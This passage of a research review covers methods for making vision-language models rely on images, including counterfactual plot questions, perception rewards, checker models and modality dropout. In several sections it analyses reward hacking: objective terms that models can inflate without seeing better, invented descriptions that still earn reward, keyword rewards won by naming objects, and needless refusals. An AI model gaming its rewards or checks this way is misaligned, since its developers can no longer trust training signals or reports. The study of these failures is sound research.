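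- *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025) found that an initial stage of language-only training harmed perception and that later reinforcement learning with images repaired the loss.

### Questions that require the picture

Ye and colleagues propose changing the questions and leaving the reward alone. They look for questions with two properties. *Visual necessity* means that a correct answer depends on evidence in the picture. *Learnability* means that the model sometimes gets the question right and sometimes wrong, since GRPO provides a training signal about correctness only from groups of answers that contain both outcomes.

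Both can be measured before training. For each question $i$, they sampled 16 answers with the picture and 16 without it, and computed

$$\Delta q_i=b_i-q_{\text{blind},i}$$

where $b_i$ is the share of correct answers with the picture and $q_{\text{blind},i}$ the share without it. A question is suitable if $\Delta q_i$ is above 0 and $b_i$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 6 times in 16 with the picture and never without it. The difference is 0.375, and the model has something to learn. If it answers another correctly 15 times with the picture and 14 times without it, the difference is only 0.06, and practice on that question will mostly reward whatever the model does without looking.

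To get questions with both properties, they used a program to generate plots. These include the counterfactual pair in which the lowest point, K8, moves sideways and the right answer changes with it. In other pairs, the change made a different point the right one or left the answer unchanged. Training used the discovery version of each question and a simpler one asking which labelled point is lowest.

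This produced 2,880 training questions on plots with 8 or 12 points. Without the pictures, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model was right in 133 of 46,080 attempts. About 93% of the questions met both conditions. For the main test, Ye and colleagues used new plots with 20 points. They also trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two versions of a scene using features such as file size and image statistics. None did much better than chance on the 20-point test plots, so these plots are less likely to contain the kind of giveaway that damaged images can.

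The training was ordinary GRPO with five answers per question and the reward split equally between correctness and format. On the 20-point plots, discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. When grey canvases replaced the test plots, accuracy was zero.

The model improved even on points it had been unable to identify. Before training, it failed to name the right point in 35 of the 200 discovery questions. It gave the correct coordinate in 14% of those 35 before training and in 63% after 30 steps.

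### The same reward with the answer in a caption

Blind training on these questions produced no gain on discovery, the reverse of the geometry result. However, the blind run also earned almost no reward for correctness. The run with captions avoids that problem because it kept both the pictures and the reward. A larger model wrote the captions without seeing the questions.

The table gives averages over three runs of 30 steps each, all tested with real plots and no captions.

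| | Training answers correct at step 30 | Discovery, 20-point plots | Find-and-bind pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 42.5% | 76.8% |
| Plots | 97–99% | 74.8% | 90.7% |
| Plots and captions | 97–99% | 54.5% | 81.1% |
| Grey canvases | 2–5% | 39.5% | 77.2% |

The runs with and without captions earned nearly the same reward by the end, but discovery accuracy improved by 12.0 points with captions and 32.3 points without them. Every run with captions did worse than every run without them. Supplying captions at test time raised discovery accuracy to 65.5% at most, so their unfamiliar absence doesn't explain the difference. The captions helped less on these denser plots, though, so a model that had learned to depend on them would still be at a disadvantage.

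This is the most direct evidence in the study that an easier channel can reduce what a model learns from the intended one. The effect was partial, as in the two-weight model, where the weaker channel still gained something. Some of the training reward also still depended on looking at the plots, because the untrained model could answer only 58% of the discovery questions about 8-point plots and 44.5% of those about 12-point plots from the captions alone.

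### Improvement after the reward levels off

In the main run, the training reward passed 0.97 out of 1 by step 13, but the model kept improving at discovery. On a separate set of 20-point plots used to track progress, accuracy was 67.5% at step 10, 80.0% at step 30 and 91.0% at step 100.

Two features of the experiment help explain this. The tracked plots were denser than the training plots, so a model could earn close to the maximum training reward and still have much to learn about crowded scenes. Also, a reward of 0.97 with perfect formatting means 94% of answers are correct. If all questions were equally hard, about a quarter of five-answer groups would still contain a mistake and so produce an update.

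Ye and colleagues also restarted the training software at steps 30, 50 and 75. Each restart reset the optimiser and moved the reference point of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have let the model change further. They recommend testing the skill itself to decide when to stop training, because neither the reward nor a benchmark average tracks it reliably.

### How much constructed data is enough?

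A developer is unlikely to want a model trained only on coordinate plots, so Ye and colleagues mixed the plots with ViRL39K, a public set of ordinary image questions, and kept the total amount of training the same.

| Share of constructed questions | Change in discovery, 20-point plots | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One-third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
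| Two-thirds | +27.0 points | 52.2% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

Training on a mixture with one-third constructed data produced 83% of the gain from training on constructed data alone, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about where it had started. The mixture did miss the improvement of about 4 points in that accuracy that came from training only on ordinary questions. Training only on plots lowered it by 9 points, mainly through worse results on multiple-choice questions. Each result comes from a single run, so the small difference between the two mixtures means little.

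### What changes inside the model

The vision encoder was frozen during training on the plots, so a picture produced the same visual tokens before and after training. The whole improvement therefore came from how the language part used those tokens.

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that learned to play simple games and find objects from images. Reinforcement learning raised the models' accuracy on separate questions about the pictures by up to about 11 points. The researchers trained small classifiers to read facts about the scene from different parts of a 3-billion-parameter model. In one game, a classifier on the vision encoder's output stayed between 66% and 69% accurate throughout training, while one on a middle layer of the language part improved from 81% to 92%.

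The language part also gave image tokens slightly more weight (attention) when computing its output. When Zhang and colleagues artificially increased that weight in the untrained model, they reproduced part of the improvement. The natural increase was small, however. Average attention to an image token, relative to all tokens, rose from 0.340 to 0.358, so attention is probably only one of several changes.

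### How far the plot experiments carry

Coordinate plots are convenient because a program can record every fact in them and change one at a time. Photographs are harder because someone has to check that a question requires the picture, and an edit can leave traces that give the answer away. Ye and colleagues haven't yet shown that this kind of training teaches a model to find things in natural images.

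The skill transferred unevenly, even among synthetic pictures. After 100 training steps on the plots, the model solved 94.8% of an independently built set of find-and-bind pairs, up from 76.8%. On marked plots in another visual style, the two main runs gained only 3.3 and 5.3 points. Training on a second constructed dataset, with three question templates, improved cued readout but not find-and-bind. Training questions therefore have to exercise the particular skill the designers want, as well as require the picture.

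The rule worked at both sizes tested. After 30 training steps on the plots, the 3-billion-parameter model's discovery accuracy on 20-point plots rose from 24.5% to 54.5%. The experiments don't show how much a far larger model would gain, since it may already find the right point before training.

### How well do the strongest models see?

Scores for the largest models show how reliably they use images now, but not how they learned to use them. In May 2026, Xiang and colleagues found that several leading models lost accuracy as physics problems moved from text into pictures between Level 1 and Level 4. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 74.0% to 46.5% and GPT-5.4 from 67.4% to 53.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 71.0% to 66.5%. A group of 100 high-school students scored 54% and 56% at those levels.

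Newer models answer simple visual questions very well, but not with complete consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter measure, which requires four correct attempts at each of the four variants, they averaged 85.8%.

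| | Single try, all questions | Strict measure, vision questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 62.4% |

The strict measure magnifies small error rates. A model that was right 98% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all 16 attempts right in only 72% of groups. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't represent everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, but nobody tested them on the strict measure. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses in the models it tested.

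Most of the remaining errors on Humanity's First Exam look like failures to see accurately, rather than a preference for another channel. An AI judge classed 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount. In about 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, which is closer to relying on memory instead of the input.

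Thinking for longer helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the model's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

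## Can the reward be made to pay for using the image?

Ordinary training sets contain many questions that a model can answer without the picture, and replacing them takes work. A developer can instead keep the questions and change the training signal so that it favors a response based on the picture over an equally correct guess. Researchers have tried this by comparing the model's outputs when the picture is clear and when it is masked, by making the model describe the picture before it reasons, and by checking what it writes about the picture. These changes raised average benchmark scores in open models, mostly with 3 to 7 billion parameters, but there is much less evidence that the models learned to see better.

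### A clear picture against a masked one

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, sorted 200 errors of GRPO-trained models by hand and traced 67% of them to misreading the picture. Their method, PAPO, computes the probability of each response twice, once with the original picture $I$ and once with a copy $I_{\text{mask}}$ in which 60% of the area is hidden:

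$$r=\frac{\pi(o\mid q,I)}{\pi(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})}$$

Here $o$ is the response and $q$ the question. A ratio of 1 means that masking made no difference. PAPO leaves the reward as it was and adds three terms to the objective that GRPO maximises:

$$+\,\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mask}}]\;-\;\eta_1 H[\pi]\;-\;\eta_2 H[\pi_{\text{mask}}]$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the model's predictions differ between the two pictures. $H$ is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and $\gamma$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set the weights. A general preference for certain wording cancels out, as it does in mDPO's image term.

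The paper computes the divergence as $r-\log r-1$, which is 0 when $r$ is 1, 0.31 when $r$ is 2, and 0.19 when $r$ is 0.5. Even a response that the clear picture makes less likely therefore adds to the objective. The term has no upper limit and doesn't depend on whether the response is right, so a model can increase it by making its predictions under the mask as different as possible from those with the clear picture, without reading the clear picture any better.

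Wang and colleagues saw training fail in this way. With $\gamma$ at 0.02 and no entropy terms, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed and filled its reasoning with unrelated tokens. With $\gamma$ at 0.04, a 3-billion-parameter model also collapsed, averaging 34.4% accuracy compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO. The entropy terms couldn't prevent collapse at this higher weight. Training collapsed sooner when the whole image was masked.

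Entropy rose for both the original and masked pictures during the collapse. This may partly be because spreading probability over thousands of tokens makes any particular response unlikely under the mask, which easily increases $r$. The entropy terms penalise this spreading, but it can't be the whole explanation, because penalising it only for the masked picture merely delayed the collapse. Penalising it for the original picture prevented the collapse, and penalising it for both gave the best scores. Even with both penalties, a model could learn to detect the mask and confidently give a different answer whenever it sees one.

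When models were trained on ViRL39K, the public set of image questions that Ye and colleagues also used, PAPO beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points at 3 billion parameters and 2.9 points at 7 billion. Most of the larger model's advantage came from one counting test, where accuracy was 89.8% with PAPO and 73.9% with GRPO. Its average advantage on the other eight test sets was 1.3 points. The paper's largest average relative gains, 17.5% across all test sets and 19.1% across those that depend most on the image, were measured against a run of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, that collapsed late in training.

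Counting objects requires the picture, so the counting result may reflect better vision. The researchers also counted errors by hand and found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO. When they attached images of random noise to text-only questions, PAPO models did about as well as the baselines or better, so the models probably had not simply learned to let any image sway their answers.

Later methods use similar comparisons in other ways. VPPO, described in *ASTERISM* (2026), updates only the tokens that depend most on the image, and *CFPO* (2026) pushes the model away from the predictions it makes when key visual details are suppressed. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) tested several of these methods with checklists of questions about what each geometry picture contains, marked regardless of the final answer. This measures perception more directly than a benchmark average does.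 The paper's own method, MSPO, gave 7,084 correct responses, only 175 (2.5%) more than PAPO.

### Scoring how much the words depend on the picture

In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, the same comparison becomes a reward for descriptions. The model writes a description, then its reasoning, then an answer. Each token $y_t$ of the description gets a score based on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

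$$s_t=\log p(y_t\mid I,q,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If "12" has a probability of 0.6 with the picture and 0.2 without it, its score is 1.10. A word like "the", which is about equally likely either way, scores close to 0. The description's score is the average over its tokens, and averages above 0.5 earn nothing extra, so the reward can't grow without limit.

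In the main experiment, MIRL proceeds as follows for each question:

1. The model writes 10 descriptions, each of which earns its score as a reward.
2. The software keeps the six descriptions with the highest scores.
3. The model completes each of the six in two ways, and the 12 answers earn the usual reward for correctness.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with MIRL on ViRL39K, averaged 70.2% on six benchmarks. DAPO averaged 69.2% with 12 answers per question and 69.8% with 16. Choosing the six descriptions at random lowered MIRL's average to 68.7%, so the selection step matters. MIRL saves computation, but its 0.4-point advantage over DAPO with 16 answers is weak evidence of better vision.

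A description can also depend on the picture and still be wrong. If a model misreads a 3 as an 8, the picture makes "8" likely, so the false statement earns as much reward as a true one would. Zhang and colleagues found that higher-scoring descriptions more often led to right answers, even after excluding questions the model could answer without the image. On MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, accuracy rose from about 32% in the lowest-scoring group to 80% in the highest. But this correlation can weaken once training pushes the score up. When the researchers raised the weight of the description reward from 0.1 to 1, the score climbed faster, but average accuracy reached only 68.8%.

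A related method avoids rewarding misreadings because it scores correct answers supplied by people or other models. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, apply it to supervised tuning, which trains a model to reproduce fixed answers and involves no reinforcement learning. Their measure is *visual information gain* (VIG):

$$\text{VIG}=L(A\mid Q)-L(A\mid Q,I)$$

$L$ is the average loss on the answer $A$ to question $Q$, and a blurred image represents the no-image case. In one example, the question asks what is on the floor near a red towel, and the answer describes a white cat beside its bowl. VIG is 0.92 with the matching photograph, 0.41 with a photograph of a cat of another colour, and −0.52 with a photograph of a dog.

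Lee and Hwang rank the training examples by VIG, keep a chosen top share, and compute the loss only on tokens in those examples whose own gain is also above the cutoff. In the data for LLaVA-1.5, an open model, "black" had a gain of 6.08 and "of" had 0.01. On benchmarks of visual understanding and hallucination, they report better use of images and less reliance on language with far fewer training tokens.

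VIG depends on what the scoring model can already recognize in an image. Lee and Hwang compute it before instruction tuning, when the model has learned only to match pictures with words at a basic level. A question about a detail the model can't yet recognize would score low, even though training on it might be valuable.

### Describing the picture first

A different approach requires the model to put what it sees into words before it reasons. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write a caption, then its reasoning, then an answer, with the reward

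$$R=r_{\text{answer}}+r_{\text{format}}+0.1\,r_{\text{caption}}$$

The caption earns a reward of 1 if the language part of the same model answers the question correctly from the caption alone, and 0 otherwise. Training used 272,600 questions from 11 public datasets.

| | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% | 82.1% |
| GRPO | 61.8% | 20.3% | 54.3% | 78.6% |
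| Visionary-R1 | 69.4% | 24.7% | 66.5% | 84.1% |

These are the largest gains over GRPO of any method here, but the caption reward accounts for only part of them. In smaller experiments on single datasets, requiring a caption without rewarding its content produced 58–71% of the improvement. Writing a caption also gives the model more text to work from, which can help its reasoning even if it perceives the image no better.

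The gains also depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the usual fixed penalty, the model collapsed into long, meaningless text. With a weaker one, it wrote a short chain of reasoning in the caption section and left the reasoning section empty. A penalty that started strong and faded avoided both problems. Xia and colleagues also told the model that checks captions to reject any that contained explanations or answers, since a caption that gave the answer would otherwise earn the reward.

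Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use almost the same check but keep its training signal separate. In a first pass, the model sees the image and writes a description, reasoning and an answer. In a second pass, it receives only the question and its description $c$, and the description earns

$$r_{\text{visual}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer from } (c,q) \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

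The software computes advantages separately for the two passes and weights them equally in the update. Three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters scored 1.5 to 3.5 points higher in average accuracy than they did when trained on the same 47,000 questions with a reward for answers only.

Both checks are least reliable when the question's wording usually gives away the answer. In the invented chart questions, the wording points to the right option 90% of the time, so a model that follows it passes the check that often, even with an empty or false description. If every description in a group passes, the check gives no reason to prefer an accurate one. A stricter reward would subtract the model's success without any description, but neither method's formula does so.

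Li and colleagues tried to measure shortcuts directly with a *language shortcut rate*, the share of responses that give the right answer but whose description doesn't let Gemini 2.5 Flash work it out. At 7 billion parameters, the reported average fell from 10.1% to 9.8% when they added the description reward. However, the plain mean of the seven benchmark figures is 8.7% with and without the reward, and the rate rose on three of the seven. The measure can also count an answer as a shortcut when the model did use the image, because a model can take a detail from the image without including it in the description.

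A better test in the same paper is ViLP, a benchmark designed to expose language shortcuts. It pairs a question with different images, only some of which fit what a model would expect from the text alone. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.1% before training, 51.3% after training with answer rewards only, and 52.6% with Vision-SR1. Answer rewards therefore produced most of the improvement, and the description reward added 1.3 points.

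### Checking what the model says it sees

Descriptions can lead to the right answer and still contain errors, so other researchers reward accuracy about the picture itself. *Perception-R1* starts from a list of facts for each training problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problems from Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams, and a text model extracted the visual facts from its correct solutions, such as "GE = 10". A manual check found 96% of the facts to be accurate. During training, a second text model judges whether each fact appears in the response, and the share that does becomes part of the reward:

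$$r_v=\frac{\text{facts that the response states correctly}}{\text{facts on the list}}$$

With only 1,442 training problems, this method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on eight benchmarks from 50.6% with GRPO to 53.0%. About one point of the gain came from a repetition penalty, which the researchers added because the perception reward made responses more repetitive. The perception reward itself added the other 1.4 points or so.

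The researchers also compared perception directly on 50 problems. *Perception-R1* did better than the untrained model on 10 and worse on two, a barely statistically significant difference ($p=0.04$). The model trained with answer rewards alone had done better than the untrained model on four and worse on two. The paper doesn't test the two trained models against each other.

This reward also has gaps. It counts the listed facts that appear but doesn't penalize false statements about anything else. The judge never sees the image, so the model can earn credit for a fact already stated in the question without looking at the image.

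Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, give the checker the picture. Their checker, Perceval, is itself a vision-language model. They trained it on responses in which a stronger model had marked statements that contradict the image. It returns the exact wording of each error, and training then lowers the advantage of those tokens:

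$$A'_t=A-\alpha\,m_t\,|A|$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a token in a flagged passage and 0 elsewhere. With the chosen $\alpha$ of 0.1, a flagged token in a wrong answer with an advantage of −1.53 drops to −1.68. In a right answer with an advantage of +0.65, it drops to +0.59.

A false statement that accompanies a right answer therefore still becomes more likely, only 10% less strongly than the rest. When every answer in a group is right, $A$ and the penalty are both 0, so a shortcut that always succeeds is never corrected. A stronger penalty might help with the first problem, but at $\alpha=0.3$ the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than with plain GRPO on V\*, a test of finding small objects in large photographs. Min and colleagues suggest that strong penalties also punish the harmless words inside flagged passages.

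At 0.1, the same model's score on V\* rose from 80.1% to 83.3%, or six more correct answers on the benchmark's 191 images. The 7-billion-parameter model gained four. Min and colleagues also argue that the model wasn't learning to deceive the checker, because the share of responses with flagged errors fell at first and then levelled off. The plateau is weak evidence, since it would also appear if the remaining errors were ones the checker misses.

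### When the checker is easy to satisfy

The main evidence against adding visual checks comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. *Reward hacking* means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. They trained Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones, with three rewards:

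- *Outcome only* scores whether the model answered or refused, given how risky the request was.
- *Answer keywords* adds credit for words that also appear in a reference answer.
- *Image keywords* adds further credit for mentioning things on a list of what the image contains, and a penalty for content words found in neither the reference nor the list.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged how many responses were reward hacking, for example because they refused needlessly or ignored the question.

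| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Adding image keywords made hacking more common at every size. The formula suggests why. The credit for mentioning $n$ of the $N$ things on the list is

$$e=1.5\sqrt{n/N}$$

The lists averaged 19 entries. For a list of that length, a response earns a reward of 0.34 for mentioning one entry and 0.77, about half the maximum, for mentioning five, whether or not the entries are relevant to the request. A model can therefore get most of the easy reward by naming a few objects.

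The differences are small, between 7 and 11 responses out of 320, but all are increases. The effect was larger when Yao and colleagues added borderline requests to the training and test data. The smallest model's hacking rate was then 30.6% with answer keywords and 36.7% with image keywords. But these figures mostly concern bad refusals and evasive answers, and don't show whether the models used the images less.

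In a separate experiment on questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the image keywords with a model that was shown the image and judged whether the response was grounded in it. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the checker is reliable. But the task changed along with the checker, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Qwen3-VL-235B was also the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so the trained model may have learned to satisfy that judge.

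*Perception-R1* makes a cleaner comparison by varying only the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, and the trained model scored 46.1% on MathVerse, below its 47.4% before training. Scores improved steadily with larger judges. Using a 32-billion-parameter vision model as the judge without any list of facts did no better than using the list, which *Perception-R1* also attributes to reward hacking.

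How the judge evaluates responses may matter as well as its size. *PaLMR* (2026) reports that scoring visual claims one response at a time is prone to the judge's biases. When the judge compared two responses, its judgments about which contained perception errors matched people's more often.

### What a blind run would show

The main evaluations of these methods rely on benchmark scores, plus a few hand-checked samples and special-purpose tests such as ViLP. They don't include blind training or counterfactual pairs like those of Ye and colleagues. Higher accuracy alone is weak evidence of better vision, as Xiang and colleagues also warn. When Ye and colleagues trained a model with ordinary GRPO on ViRL39K, the training set for PAPO and MIRL, its accuracy rose but it got no better at finding a described point in a plot.

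A blind run would be especially informative for PAPO. If every training image is black, masking it changes nothing, so the ratio $r$ is always 1 and the contrast term disappears, leaving GRPO with entropy penalties. If blind PAPO still beat blind GRPO, the advantage would have to come from those penalties rather than from learning to use the image.

*MIRAGE* found that models readily describe images they haven't received. In Visionary-R1 and Vision-SR1, an invented description earns the reward whenever the question's wording is enough to answer it. A blind run, with the images withheld, would measure how often this happens. A high rate would mean that the reward depends little on seeing the image.

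Researchers could run counterfactual pairs on the existing models without further training. The pairs would test whether a model reads the picture accurately, because they contain no masks to detect and give no credit for misreadings. PAPO's contrast term and MIRL's description score do not test this.

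## What does hiding an input during training do?

Besides changing the questions or the reward, a developer can hide an input in some training examples so that the model can't always depend on it. Researchers call this *modality dropout*. It can teach a model to rely on both inputs, on the intended one, or on the shortcut, depending on which input the developer hides and whether a correct answer still earns reward when that input is hidden.

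### The original method

Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *ModDrop*, developed the technique for a network that recognises Italian hand gestures. Its inputs were video of each hand, the positions of the body's joints, and sound. Training has four steps:

1. Train a separate network on each input.
2. Connect these networks through shared layers that at first simply average their predictions.
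3. For each training example, set each input to zero with a probability of 10%, independently of the others.
4. Predict the gesture from whatever remains, compare the prediction with the correct label, and update the weights.

Neverova and colleagues used ModDrop to keep the network from learning false connections between inputs and to help it cope when an input was missing. Their evidence is stronger for the second aim. When the joint positions were missing, accuracy was 38.4% without ModDrop and 92.8% with it. With all inputs present, accuracy was 96.8% either way, so a test on complete inputs would not have shown how heavily the network trained without ModDrop depended on the joint positions.

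### Two channels and one target

The two-weight linear model shows how hiding inputs changes reliance. Let $u$ be the contribution of the intended channel and $v$ that of the other, with a target of 1. Without dropout, any pair with $u+v=1$ fits perfectly. Now suppose a developer hides each channel alone in a share $p$ of the examples. The average squared error is

$$L=(1-2p)(1-u-v)^2+p(1-u)^2+p(1-v)^2$$

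The first term covers examples with both channels, and the other two cover examples with only one. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a single solution:

$$u=v=\frac{1-p}{2-3p}$$

At $p=0.2$, each channel contributes 0.57. The solution doesn't depend on the channels' strengths, so a stronger channel ends with no advantage, but the strengths affect how long training takes. With strengths of 3 and 1 and the earlier step size of 0.05, the contributions are 0.89 and 0.16 after 10 steps, and 0.64 and 0.48 after 100 steps.

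If the developer hides only the unwanted channel, the error is

$$L=(1-p)(1-u-v)^2+p(1-u)^2$$

which reaches zero only at $u=1$ and $v=0$. Hiding only the intended channel gives the opposite result. In the table, 1 is the answer that the intended channel indicates, −1 is the opposite answer, and 0 is no answer at all.

| Channel hidden in training | $u$ | $v$ | Output when the channels agree | Output when they disagree | Output when the intended channel is missing |
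|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone, $p=0.2$ | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Only the unwanted one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the intended one | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Papers on modality dropout often mix the goal of making a model work when an input is missing with the goal of making it rely on the right input when both are present. In the linear model these goals conflict. Hiding each channel in turn produces a model that works with either one alone but can't resolve disagreements between them. Hiding only the unwanted channel produces a model that follows the intended channel when the two disagree but fails when that channel is missing. A larger network could learn to follow the intended channel when it is present and the other when it isn't, but hiding the two with equal frequency doesn't train it to prefer the intended one.

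How often the developer hides the unwanted channel also matters. Suppose that channel is the stronger one, again by 3 to 1. After 100 steps, the intended channel contributes 0.64 if the developer hides the unwanted one in 20% of examples, and 0.91 if the developer hides it in 50%.

### Sensors in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning experiments with several sensors show a similar equalising effect. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), Liu, Siravuru and colleagues trained agents to drive a simulated racing car using a camera, a laser range finder, and physical readings such as speed and position. During training, they randomly hid some of these inputs from the agents, but never all three at once.

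To measure reliance, Liu and colleagues compared how strongly the driving responded to small changes in the camera image and in the other readings. A ratio of 1 means equal sensitivity. Dropout lowered the ratio from 1.65 to 1.28 with one learning algorithm and from 1.46 to 1.17 with another. The agents therefore relied more equally on the two inputs, which is useful if any sensor may fail but doesn't make them rely more on a sensor the designers trust more.

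They also report that sensor noise lowered the score by 9.8% with dropout and by 51.7% in a baseline. But the baseline was a set of single-sensor agents with a controller that chose between them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

Bohez et al. (2017, *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*) hid only the sensors they expected to fail. Their robot had to drive to a soda can and pick it up, using one laser scanner on its body and two in the corners of the arena, connected by Wi-Fi. In simulation, a robot always trained with all three scanners did worse than random movement when the remote scanners were missing. A robot trained with each remote scanner missing half the time did about as well as one trained with the onboard scanner alone. When all three scanners worked, it did almost as well as the robot always trained with all three.

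The linear model would predict that the robot no longer uses the remote scanners, but it assumes that both channels carry the same information. The remote scanners could detect a can behind the robot, and the onboard scanner could not. One-sided dropout therefore does not necessarily stop a model from using information that only the hidden channel provides.

Adding dropout during reinforcement learning gave poor results. Bohez and colleagues first trained the network with every scanner working, then, with some scanners missing, trained it to reproduce its earlier estimates of each action's value.

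A developer can also remove the unwanted input completely. According to *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), robots that learn from demonstrations rely too heavily on readings of their own position and overfit to the movements they were shown. Removing those readings raised average success from 0% to 85% in tests at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. Removal is an option only when the remaining input is sufficient, and these robots had two wide-angle wrist cameras to capture everything the task required.

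### Hiding whichever input dominates

Fixed dropout rates ignore how well the model is learning from each input. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, adjust the rate during training. They argue that the more informative input suppresses learning from the others, much as in overshadowing. With two inputs, their method works as follows:

1. For each batch of examples, estimate the probability that each input's own contribution gives to the correct label.
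2. Divide one input's average by the other's to get a ratio $\rho$.
3. If $\rho$ is above 1, hide that input in the next batch with probability

$$q=q_{\text{base}}\,[1+\lambda\tanh(\rho-1)]$$

and leave the weaker input alone.

The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap widens. With invented settings of $q_{\text{base}}=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a ratio of 1.5 gives a 37% chance of hiding the dominant input.

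Their second method, a form of *gradient rebalancing*, leaves every input visible and shrinks the dominant input's weight updates instead. It multiplies them by

$$k=1-\alpha\tanh(\rho-1)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and adds some random noise to the updates. On a test of recognising emotions from faces and voices, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 75.1% with adaptive hiding and 74.6% with rebalancing. On three other datasets, with the inputs combined in the same way, the gains were 1.4 to 4.0 points and 0.9 to 2.4 points.

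In the linear model, rebalancing the channels by halving the stronger one's updates changes the 90–10 split to 82–18, but every pair of weights that adds up to 1 still fits perfectly. Hiding the stronger channel can overcome complete blocking, which rebalancing can't do.

Both methods also weaken whichever input dominates, even if it is the intended one. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) instead chooses which input to weaken. Its method shrinks the updates for a robot's readings of its own position when the robot is changing from one motion to another, so that the robot learns more from the camera.

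### A robot that loses its cameras

*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive hiding on a two-armed robot. The robot's network had about 471 million weights and learned from 100 human demonstrations per task rather than from reward. It received camera images, a written instruction and the motor currents, which indicate contact and force.

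At each training step, the software measured the share of attention the network gave to each input. In some examples in the next step, it hid the input that had received the largest share. The chance of hiding it rose from 0 to 60%, then returned to 0 before training ended. The training objective also included a bonus for spreading attention evenly.

Shikada and colleagues gave the robot six tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a zipper, with five attempts at each. In the camera-loss test, all the images went blank for a random 10% of the short action sequences that the network planned.

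| | Successes with working cameras | Successes with camera loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

Targeted dropout clearly helped the robot survive brief camera failures. The poor result for random dropout is harder to interpret, because that version also lacked the bonus for even attention. In the targeted version, the bonus alone brought vision's share of attention to 0.37 before hiding began. Hiding lowered the share to 0.19, but it returned to 0.37 when hiding stopped. With random dropout, vision's share ended at 0.95. The bonus may therefore explain much of the final balance in the targeted version. Because the bonus trains attention directly, even attention is weak evidence that the robot's actions depended evenly on the inputs.

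The experiment doesn't test whether the robot relied on the right input when all its inputs worked. With working cameras, the robot completed the zipper task in three of five attempts after ordinary training and in none after targeted dropout. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may make precise grasping harder, though five attempts are too few to establish this.

### Hiding the input that matters

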